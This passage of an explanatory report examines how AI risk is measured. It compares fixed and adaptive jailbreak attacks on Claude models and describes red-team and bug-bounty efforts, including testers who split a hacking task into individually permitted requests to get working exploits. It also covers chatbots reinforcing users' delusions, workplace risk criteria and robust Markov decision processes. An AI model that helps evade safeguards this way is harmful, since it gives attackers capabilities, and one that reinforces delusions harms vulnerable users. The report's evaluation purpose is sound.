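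The gap in the tail may be due to chance. The two intervals overlap widely, although the difference could still be real because both models answered the same prompts. A paired comparison would show whether it is, but Abhishek and colleagues print paired intervals for only six of the 55 pairs of models, and not for this one. The size of the gap also depends on the logarithm. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the two tails differ by only 0.003.

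Ranking all eleven models by CVaR instead of the mean swaps only these two. The abstract mentions more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar average risk, but in the results, any two models whose CVaRs differ by a factor of two also have means that differ at least 2.8-fold. SHARP therefore shows well how to report a tail, but it is rather weak evidence that means mislead in practice.

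The test also doesn't cover repeated attempts or prompts adapted to the model, both of which matter for misuse. Each model answered each prompt only once. A refusal lowers the harm score even when the user needed an answer. Abhishek and colleagues caution that the scores are not calibrated to real-world harm.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same requests

To see how much an adaptive attacker adds, testers need to run both kinds of attack on the same models with the same requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) did this for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. An open model without safety training was used as the attacker. The table shows confirmed successes out of attempts for four families of attack.

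| Attack family | Uses the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h4rm3l | No | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) |
| PAP | No | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) |
| PAIR | Yes | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) |
| TAP | Yes | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) |

The PAIR campaigns covered only some subcategories, and a different set for each model, so h4rm3l and TAP give the cleanest comparison. TAP's success rate per attempt was 50 times that of h4rm3l against Opus 4.8 and 139 times that of h4rm3l against Fable 5.

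Part of that gap comes from what counts as an attempt. h4rm3l applies six fixed transformations to every request, and each counts as a separate attempt, while a whole TAP search, with up to three rounds of prompts, counts as one. h4rm3l broke at most 80 requests on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5, and it broke fewer if several transformations succeeded on the same request. TAP broke 667 and 393. Counted per request, the adaptive attack therefore succeeded at least 8 times as often against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as often against Fable 5.

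Not all of this advantage comes from adapting to replies. Just over half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 came in the first round, before the attacker would have had a reply to learn from. PAP, which also tailors its wording to each request but uses no feedback, did far better than h4rm3l against both models. The comparison therefore mixes the benefits of tailored prompts, extra tries and feedback.

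During an attack, one model scored the responses and flagged apparent successes. A panel of five models from five different companies then judged each flagged response, and Franco counted a response as a success only if at least four of them found it harmful. For TAP, the panel confirmed 54% of the flagged responses from Opus 4.8 and 60% of those from Fable 5. The panel saw only flagged responses, so it couldn't catch successes that the first model had missed.

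The absolute rates depend heavily on the four-out-of-five rule. For TAP and PAP together, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeed 5.76% of the time under that rule, 10.39% if one judge is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree. Fable 5 has the lower rate under every threshold. Nobody has audited the judgments by hand at scale, so the ranking of these two models is more reliable than either model's percentage.

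Much of Fable 5's better score also comes from its empty responses. It returned a non-empty response to 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got a response, the success rate was 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. An empty response gives an attacker nothing, so the overall rates of 5.02% and 8.52% are the right ones for judging the systems as tested. But Fable 5 might lose most of its advantage if a developer made it respond more often.

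Franco added Claude Fable 5.1 some months later, using only TAP and PAP. The results for all three models show how much an average over requests can differ from the rate in one area of harm.

| Model | Average over TAP and PAP attempts | Most exposed subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 26.7% (phishing and ransomware) |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 21.7% (misinformation) |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 45.6% (psychological manipulation) |

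For someone who wants help with psychological manipulation, the relevant rate is the 45.6%, not the average. The smallest subcategories contain only 28 requests, so chance can inflate the highest of the 55 subcategory rates. Fable 5.1 was also tested against a newer attacker model than the other two models were, which makes its higher rates hard to interpret. Still, the models have different weak spots, which is a reason for a company to check the subcategories closest to its own product before it chooses a model by its average.

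### Who moves last

h4rm3l's low success rates are evidence that six published transformations rarely work. They don't support Franco's broader conclusion that obfuscation alone no longer works against leading models. A developer can train a model against any published attack before release, so a low success rate for a fixed attack may show little more than that the developer trained against it.

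A small example shows why the order of moves matters. A developer can install one of two filters, and an attacker can use one of two attacks.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Filter 2 | Succeeds | Blocked |

If the attacker has to commit first, the attack never succeeds, because the developer installs the matching filter. But if the developer commits first, the attacker picks the attack that the filter doesn't block and always succeeds. The developer moves last in a test with a fixed attack set, whereas the attacker moves last after release.

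In general, let f(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. Then

maxₐ min_d f(a, d) ≤ min_d maxₐ f(a, d).

The left side is the attacker's best result when the developer moves last, and the right side is the result when the attacker moves last. The inequality holds because, for any attack a′ and any defence d′, the lowest success rate of a′ over all defences is at most f(a′, d′), which is at most the highest success rate of any attack against d′. This includes the a′ that makes the left side largest and the d′ that makes the right side smallest.

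Experiments with published defences fit this pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences using both human attackers and automated methods. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), guards that had cut a fixed attack's success rate to nearly zero failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted to them.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is harder to measure precisely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, against the small open model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases. The fixed attacks might also have succeeded more than 21.7% of the time on that subset, so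 some of the 20-point gap may come from the choice of cases.

The results of adaptive attacks can also go out of date. PAP succeeded on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The two tests used different attacker models, which may explain part of the rise, but a company that upgraded to Fable 5.1 because of the earlier result would have been relying on a test of Fable 5.

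### One attack for every request

All the rates so far count successes request by request, whether or not the same attack produced them. The table shows a system in which every request has some attack that works, but there is no universal jailbreak.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Request B | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Request C | Fails | Fails | Works |

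The system passes a test that requires only that no single attack work on every request, since the best single attack succeeds on 33% of them. It fails the stricter test that at least one request withstand every attack, because an attacker who can switch attacks succeeds on every request.

Request-specific jailbreaks suit a person who wants one answer and is willing to search for it, but they are slow for a project with many steps. If each of 20 steps needs its own five-hour search, the project takes 100 hours of searching. A universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find covers all 20 steps, and once somebody posts it online, other people can use it without searching.

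The difference between "nearly all" and "all" also matters for long projects. If an attack works on 90% of requests and its failures are independent, it has only a 12% chance of working on every step of a 20-step project. The attacker would need other attacks for the steps where it fails.

In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak in cybersecurity as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks, and a task-specific jailbreak as one that unblocks a particular task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, puts more weight on what the attacker can do with the answers. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the staff who simulate attacks), describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let people carry out harmful processes that take many interactions with the model. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies contrasts this with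 getting a model to say something toxic once.

Anthropic often reports universal jailbreaks separately from success rates. For an earlier version of the classifiers that screen conversations with its models, Anthropic reported the lowest attack success rate of any it had tested and no known universal jailbreak. Neither result implies the other. A system could block 99% of a mixed set of attacks, and the 1% that succeed could still include a universal jailbreak.

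The distinction came up in a US government decision in June 2026. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The Commerce Department nevertheless barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from public use. A narrow jailbreak can be serious if the one thing it makes possible is dangerous enough, and the severity of this one remained in dispute.

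After restoring access, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Universality is only one of its four components. The others are how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0 for universality but can still be rated above 0 overall.

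In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak was one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to use on a model that greatly helps attackers. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find and stayed secret might not reach that level. "No critical-severity jailbreak" is therefore a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak", although it may better reflect the risk that the public faces.

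### How long experts need

When testers break every system, a yes-or-no result doesn't separate strong safeguards from weak ones. Davies said in December 2025 that the AISI team had jailbroken every model it had tried, and compared models by how long this took. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

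Davies calls time a rough metric. The 10 minutes the team took to break the first model included little searching, for example, because the team used a public attack it already knew. The 40-fold difference partly reflects whether the developer had dealt with known attacks.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject of the request. For one model, Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse, the area its developer had protected most, and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Quoting only the five-hour figure would be badly misleading about those other categories. The latest models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

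The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the lab's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI needed a few hours to find a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. With about two more days of work, the testers extended it to tasks in which the model acts over several turns, but it worked only some of the time and didn't reliably complete long tasks. AISI warned that these results were interim and that the time spent did not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

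By June 5, 2026, participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks, had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones. But they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, couldn't automate attacks through the programming interface, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. They also had to complete whole tasks, whereas AISI's first success involved single questions. A specialist team with better tools may learn more in a few hours than participants could in a thousand hours under those conditions.

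The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests, again without finding a universal jailbreak. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted use, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests that its policy also allows. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. A test that judges each response separately might record no failures in such a session, because the harm comes from combining the responses.

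## Users: risk spread evenly or concentrated on a few

Failure rates over requests or attempts don't establish how many different people the harmful responses reach, or whether the same people keep getting them.

### From conversations to people

Suppose a chatbot has one million users who each hold 100 conversations a year, and 10,000 of those 100 million conversations are harmful. The rate per conversation is 0.01%, but the risk per person depends on how the harmful conversations are spread across users.

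| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per conversation | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Users with at least one harmful conversation | about 9,950 | 100 |
| Users with two or more | about 49 | 100 |
| Harmful conversations per person among the 100 worst-affected users | about 1.5 | 100 |

If the risk is spread evenly, every conversation has the same 0.01% chance of being harmful, so a user who has 100 conversations has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^100, or just under 1%, of having at least one harmful conversation. If the risk is concentrated on 100 users, all of their conversations are harmful and no other user has a harmful one.

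To judge which case is safer, a developer needs to know both how many users are affected and how much harm each of them bears. The concentrated case affects about one-hundredth as many users, and it may be about 100 times better if the harm is a wrong cooking time. But if the chatbot encourages a delusion, 100 people who get this encouragement in every conversation may be far worse off than 10,000 who get it once.

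Uneven use also concentrates risk. OpenAI reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that less than 2% of them use it for over three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If the average were 15 minutes and 2% of teenagers used it for three hours every day, that 2% would account for about a quarter of all teenage use. If each minute carried the same chance of harm for everyone, their daily risk would be 12 times the average.

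### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Researchers who train image and text classifiers have a standard way to check whether errors fall mainly on one group. They divide the test data into groups, compute the accuracy in each, and report the lowest. *NeuronTune* (2025) gives the formula

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of Acc(f, D_g),

where f is the model and D_g is the test data from group g.

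A common test is Waterbirds, in which a model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. With ordinary training, a model averaged 90.7% accuracy but reached only 64.9% in its worst group, according to *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025).

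Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model for its worst group instead of its average. Let L_g(θ) be the mean loss on group g for a model with weights θ, and let w_g be the group's share of the training data. The two objectives are

- ordinary training: choose θ to minimise Σ_g w_g L_g(θ)
- group DRO: choose θ to minimise max_g L_g(θ).

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and another 5%. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the large group and 0.9 on the small one, while model B has a loss of 0.2 on both. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it selects A, which averages 0.14 against 0.2 for B. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, so it selects B, whose highest is 0.2 against 0.9 for A.

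Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective alone fails on large neural networks. Such a network can fit every training example perfectly, so the loss is near zero even in the worst group, and training has nothing left to improve. The errors appear only on new data. The researchers therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training examples, for instance by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

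Later results show that group DRO works much better on some datasets than on others. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists it at 93.5% average and 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but 89.9% and 70.0% on CivilComments, where a model has to recognise toxic online comments and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. Training for the worst group still left a gap of about 20 points on CivilComments. The simpler method of giving small groups more weight did about as well, with 72.0% worst-group accuracy.

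Group DRO also requires a group label for each training example. According to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), such labels are rarely available in practice, and the accuracy of an automatic method for producing them was as low as 20% for some minority groups. Wrong class labels may also cause problems, since mislabelled examples can give a group a high loss. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test for this in which up to 60% of the labels in minority groups are corrupted.

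Some methods train without group labels. On Waterbirds, minimising the CVaR of the loss over all training examples raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 73.1%, with a wide margin of error of 7.1 points. *SAGE* (2026) lists DISC, a newer method of this kind, at 88.7%, close to group DRO. But researchers still need group labels to calculate these scores. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across subgroups that the researchers defined in advance.

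A model can therefore be less accurate on an unlabelled group than on the reported worst group. For example, a model that is 90% accurate on landbirds in front of water might be 95% accurate on those photographed by day and 45% accurate on the tenth photographed at night. Splitting groups can lower worst-group accuracy but can't raise it, so the figure for a short list of groups is an upper limit on the figure for a finer list.

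CVaR offers some protection here, because no group that makes up at least 5% of the data, labelled or not, can have a higher mean loss than the worst 5% of cases. But if a classifier is wrong 9% of the time, the worst 5% of cases are all errors, so CVaR only limits a group's error rate to 100%, which is no limit at all.

### Users in distress

A bad chatbot response may be unusually harmful to the small group of users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble. It also reports how often responses from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and from an update that October complied with the company's rules in difficult test conversations.

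| | Weekly users | Messages | Compliance, August version | Compliance, October update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide, self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

Each column averages over something different. The user figures average over everyone active in a given week, and the message figures average over every message they sent. The compliance rates average over more than 1,000 conversations for each kind of trouble. OpenAI selected these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses. The compliance rates in the top row cover mental health conversations more broadly.

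Gizmodo calculated that 0.07% of weekly users was about 560,000 people, and that they sent about 1.8 million messages with signs of psychosis or mania, or roughly three each. Dividing messages by users would be wrong for suicide, because OpenAI's user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Multiplying the 560,000 people by the 8% of test responses that didn't comply would also be wrong, because the test conversations are harder than ordinary ones and a response that breaks one of OpenAI's rules isn't necessarily harmful. OpenAI estimated that the update cut the rate of non-compliant responses in recent real conversations by 65% to 80%. But it gave no starting rate, so a 65% cut could leave 35 non-compliant responses in every 1,000 or 35 in every million.

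A new model can do worse than its predecessor on hard cases but better in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, which the company describes as closer to a worst case. It did better in early measurements with real users, with high statistical confidence. Most of the other early measurements had wide error bars because undesired responses were rare.

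OpenAI has since reported further improvements without giving the starting rates. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. That could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves four responses in ten unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten. The number of people affected has probably grown. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion, so if the 2025 shares still hold, about 700,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

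Transluce, an outside research organisation, found large differences between models when it simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of the users as difficult edge cases, so these rates don't apply directly to the public.

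Judging the risk to people in distress requires knowing what share of them receive at least one seriously harmful response over a period such as a month. If 1% of 560,000 such people did, that would be 5,600 people, but only 0.0007% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. None of the published percentages can be converted into the share of people in distress who receive such a response.

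Measuring the risk to a small group of users is hard because the developer first has to find them. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in psychosis, and a detector finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or 999 people. If 10% of those in psychosis receive a harmful response and nobody else does, the rate among flagged users is only 4.7%, less than half the true rate. The 100 people the detector missed don't appear in the result. Judging the responses is also hard, because clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

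Testers can count people or accounts instead of messages. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account. The parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the test, said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Either way, testers could not have learned from an average over messages that a new account might go without protection.

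### Individual and societal risk

Safety regulators have long distinguished risk to one person from risk to many. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the approach of the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Individual risk is one person's chance of coming to harm, usually stated as the chance of death per year. Societal risk concerns accidents that harm many people at once.

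Individual risk and group risk can change separately. As the consultancy Primatech explains, a second operator working in the same place faces the same individual risk as the first, but the risk to the group goes up.

| Individual risk of death per year | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable |
| Between that limit and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
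| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

For societal risk, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, reports that criteria for societal risk vary widely, whereas the oil, gas and petrochemical industries broadly accept the same levels of intolerable individual risk worldwide.

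HSE wrote these guidelines for industrial hazards, but they also show why an average over users isn't enough to call a chatbot safe. Suppose 100 of a product's million users each face a 1 in 100 chance of death per year from using it, and the others face none. The average risk is 1 in 1,000,000 per year, at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region, but each of the 100 faces a risk 100 times HSE's limit for the public.

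A low individual risk can also add up to many deaths in a large population. If a billion people each faced a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death each year, about 1,000 of them would die annually. HSE's figure for societal risk wouldn't cover these deaths, because they would happen one at a time and not in a single accident. A company with a billion users therefore needs a limit on total harm as well as a limit for each person.

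### Accidents and misuse

The examples so far concern accidents, which usually harm the user. In those cases, it matters who is harmed and how much. Misuse mostly harms other people, and one capable user may be enough to cause that harm.

Suppose ten of a million users want to carry out a serious attack, and each has a 20% chance of getting the help they need from a model. On average, two of the million users will get that help, which is a tiny rate per person, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If only one of the ten has the skills to use the answers, the chance that someone gets help they can use is 20%. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many dangerous users there are and how capable they are.

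Concentration also matters in misuse, because one person can combine harmful answers. Someone with 100 of them may be able to complete a project, whereas 100 people with one each could perhaps do little. Safeguards that treat each conversation separately can miss a user who collects answers across many. OpenAI now has a model write short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In its tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The tests didn't cover biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI says it may extend the method to them.

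### Can anyone estimate the worst user's risk?

Nobody can estimate the risk to the single worst-off user among a billion, because that maximum may depend on one person's unusual circumstances and can change whenever somebody new signs up. This is one objection to worst-case claims about users, but a developer with the right data can still make more modest claims.

A claim about a group might be that at most 1% of users with signs of psychosis receive a harmful response in a month. To test this, the developer needs a definition of the group, a random sample of its members, and a month of each member's conversations. If the true share is near 1%, about 1,500 people are enough for a margin of half a percentage point. If the group makes up 0.07% of users, a random sample of all users would need over two million people to include 1,500 members of the group, so sampling from the group directly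 takes much less work.

A quantile claim might be that for 99% of users, fewer than 1% of conversations are harmful. Testing it requires many conversations per user, because short histories are misleading. A user whose true rate is 2% has a 13% chance of having no harmful conversations in 100. In the even case at the start of this section, 49 users had two or more harmful conversations although everyone faced the same risk. A developer can separate luck from real differences by estimating how the risk varies across users, much as Feng and colleagues did across requests. The developer should also calculate the quantile within the vulnerable group, since a claim about 99% of all users can hold whatever happens to 0.07% of them.

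A claim about risk to an individual could follow HSE's approach and replace the actual worst-off person with a hypothetical one, such as someone with a stated pattern of life who is highly exposed to the hazard. Transluce's invented users could fill this role for chatbots, although a real person may be worse off than any of them. To show with 95% confidence that a model harms a given invented user in fewer than 1% of conversations, testers need 299 independent conversations without a failure. Testing all 157 users this way would take about 47,000 conversations with one model, nearly as many as Transluce ran for all 77 variants.

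## Environments: averages and worst cases in reinforcement learning

The same AI agent, used in the same way, can pose different risks in different settings. For example, its tools may time out more often in one setting, or its standing instructions may be looser. Researchers have studied decisions in uncertain environments since at least the 1970s, and much of their mathematics is now part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

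The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads to a next state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action, and together they form the transition model, P. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected return is the average total reward, in which later rewards count for less:

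R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over chance.

An example in Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a starting state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p, and action 2 does so with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the agent lands in the bad state. In both cases it then goes back to the start. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that reached the good state every time would have a return of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or 4.74. If p is 0.9, always choosing action 1 gives an expected return of 4.26. If the designer has misjudged the environment and p is really 0.1, the same policy gives an expected return of 0.47.

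### The worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set of models, U, called the uncertainty set. The best policy is the one whose expected return is highest under the worst model in the set:

max over π of [min over P in U of R(π, P)].

Because higher returns are better, the worst case here is a minimum, whereas for losses it is a maximum.

This formula takes the worst case over models but still averages over chance within each one. Suppose a safe policy always earns 9, while a risky policy earns 20 in most episodes and −1,000 in the few that end in a crash. If the set contains only a model with a 1% chance of a crash, the risky policy has an expected return of 9.8 and beats the safe policy, even though one episode in 100 ends in a crash. If the set also contains a model with a 2% chance, the risky policy's worst expected return drops to −0.4 and the safe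 policy is better. A robust policy protects against a wrong estimate of the odds, but limiting the harm within a single episode requires a separate constraint.

The designer also has to choose the set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) describes it as a safety region around the estimated transition probabilities. If the region is too small, the real environment may lie outside it, and the guarantee no longer applies. If it is too large, the policy gives up return to guard against environments that will never occur.

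### Static and dynamic uncertainty

Researchers imagine an opponent, called nature, that picks the model from the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes static uncertainty, where nature's choice stays the same throughout, from dynamic uncertainty, where nature can choose again at every step. Unlabelled hot and cold taps in a hotel room are a static uncertainty, since a guest who tries them once knows which is which for the whole stay. Traffic on the way to the airport is closer to a dynamic uncertainty.

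In the button example, suppose p is either 0 or 1, so exactly one button works, but the agent doesn't know which. With static uncertainty, it can press a random button on the first visit and the working one on every later visit. Its guaranteed expected return is 0.45 from the first visit plus 3.84 from the later ones, or 4.29. With dynamic uncertainty, nature can swap the buttons before each press, so earlier presses don't help. The agent's best policy is to press at random every time, which guarantees only 2.37.

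If p can take any value from 0 to 1, the gap between 4.29 and 2.37 disappears and the guaranteed return is 2.37 in both versions. Nature can then fix p at 0.5, which makes the buttons equally good and leaves the agent nothing to learn.

### Rectangular sets and Iyengar's result

An uncertainty set U is (s,a)-rectangular if it is the product of smaller sets U(s, a), one for each pair of state and action, so that the transition probabilities for each pair can be chosen separately. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle contains every combination of a horizontal position from one range and a vertical position from another. In an s-rectangular set, the transition probabilities for different states can be chosen separately, but those for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

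The button example is s-rectangular because the two buttons share the number p. If nature could set each button separately, it would make both fail, and every policy would return 0. Pressing at random helps only because the buttons can't both fail and nature has to set them before it sees which one the agent presses. Grand-Clément relates (s,a)-rectangular sets to games in which each player sees the other's move before replying, and s-rectangular sets to games in which both players move at once.

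In 2005 the operations researcher Garud Iyengar proved that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst-case return for (s,a)-rectangular sets. For a discounted return with no fixed end, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Fix a policy that depends only on the current state. Nature then has an MDP of its own, in which it picks transition probabilities for each state and action so as to minimise the agent's return.
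2. An MDP of this kind always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state. Nature therefore gains nothing by changing its choices over time.
3. Because the set is (s,a)-rectangular, nature's fixed choices for all the pairs fit together into one model in the set. Static nature can pick that model at the start.

The agent also has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. It can be computed from the equation

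v(s) = maxₐ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where v(s) is the guaranteed return from state s, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. One starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right side, and repeats with the result. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 an error of 10 is below 0.1 after 44 rounds. This method of working with one step at a time is called dynamic programming.

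For arbitrary sets the problem is much harder. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) points out that finding the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. The best policy may also have to depend on everything that has happened so far. The paper proves that rectangular sets are the only ones that dynamic programming can handle for every choice of rewards.

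### States with a shared cause

Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic when one cause affects several states. Suppose a drone delivers a parcel and flies back. It has a 10% chance of failing on a leg against the wind and never fails on a leg with the wind. If the wind blows from the same direction all day, exactly one leg is against it, so the drone completes 90% of its trips whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set lets the wind differ between legs, so its worst case has both legs against the wind and the drone completing only 81% of its trips.

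The smallest rectangular set that contains both wind directions also contains a headwind on both legs, in which the drone completes 81% of trips. A company that compares worst cases would choose a van that completes 85%, although the drone is better in either wind. The company should check whether the wind can turn while the drone is at the customer's door before it rejects the 81% as unrealistic. If the wind can turn then, the uncertainty is dynamic and 81% is the correct worst case.

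Goyal and Grand-Clement proposed a way to link the uncertainty in different states while keeping the problem solvable. In their model, the transition probabilities for every state and action are a fixed mixture of a few underlying factors, and only the factors can vary. In two numerical examples, the resulting policy had a better worst case and did better under the estimated model than a policy based on an s-rectangular set.

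Later work by Grand-Clément and colleagues makes that advantage harder to attribute to the shared factors. They proved that a factor set gives the same worst-case return as the smallest rectangular set containing it if rewards don't depend on the next state. Goyal and Grand-Clément's rewards meet this condition, so the gain in their examples presumably came from comparing with a different rectangular set.

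In a small example from Goyal and Grand-Clement that helps explain the theorem, two states have the same unknown transition probabilities. In each state, the worst probabilities are those that send the agent to states with low future returns, so the same probabilities are worst in both. Allowing the probabilities to differ between the two states would therefore not lower the worst-case return. A flood that slows every road is a shared cause of this kind, and a rectangular set doesn't overstate its danger. The drone's wind is different because the direction that hurts one leg helps the other.

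When a shared cause has only a few possible values, checking each value is a simple alternative to using a rectangular set. The company can compute the drone's return under each of the two wind directions and take the lower one. This gives the right worst case for a given policy, although finding the best policy may still be hard.

Grand-Clément's notes, dated November 2026, combine these results with newer ones on probabilities that change over time and on non-rectangular sets. ChatGPT found the proofs that two of the problems in the notes are NP-hard. The notes deal with finitely many states and actions, mostly few enough to write down the transition model. A language-model agent's state includes its whole conversation and every file it can reach, so nobody can list the transition probabilities. Testers instead try the agent in a limited number of environments and combine the results.

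### Five ways to combine environments

Let J(π, e) be the expected return of policy π in environment e, and let w(e) be the weight of that environment, where the weights sum to 1.

| Criterion | Policy to choose |
|---|---|
| Mean | Highest Σ w(e) J(π, e) |
| Percentile | Highest level y such that J(π, e) ≥ y in environments with a total weight of at least 1 − ε |
| CVaR | Highest value of max over y of {y − (1/α) Σ w(e) max[y − J(π, e), 0]}, the mean return in the worst share α of environments |
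| Worst case | Highest minₑ J(π, e) |
| Minimax regret | Lowest maxₑ [J*(e) − J(π, e)], where J*(e) is the best return that any available policy achieves in e |

Domain randomization usually aims for a high mean return across environments. Trainers vary a simulator at random between episodes so that a robot, for example, learns to walk on both slippery and rough floors. Delage and Mannor proposed a percentile criterion for Markov decision processes in 2010. Regret is the return a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same environment.

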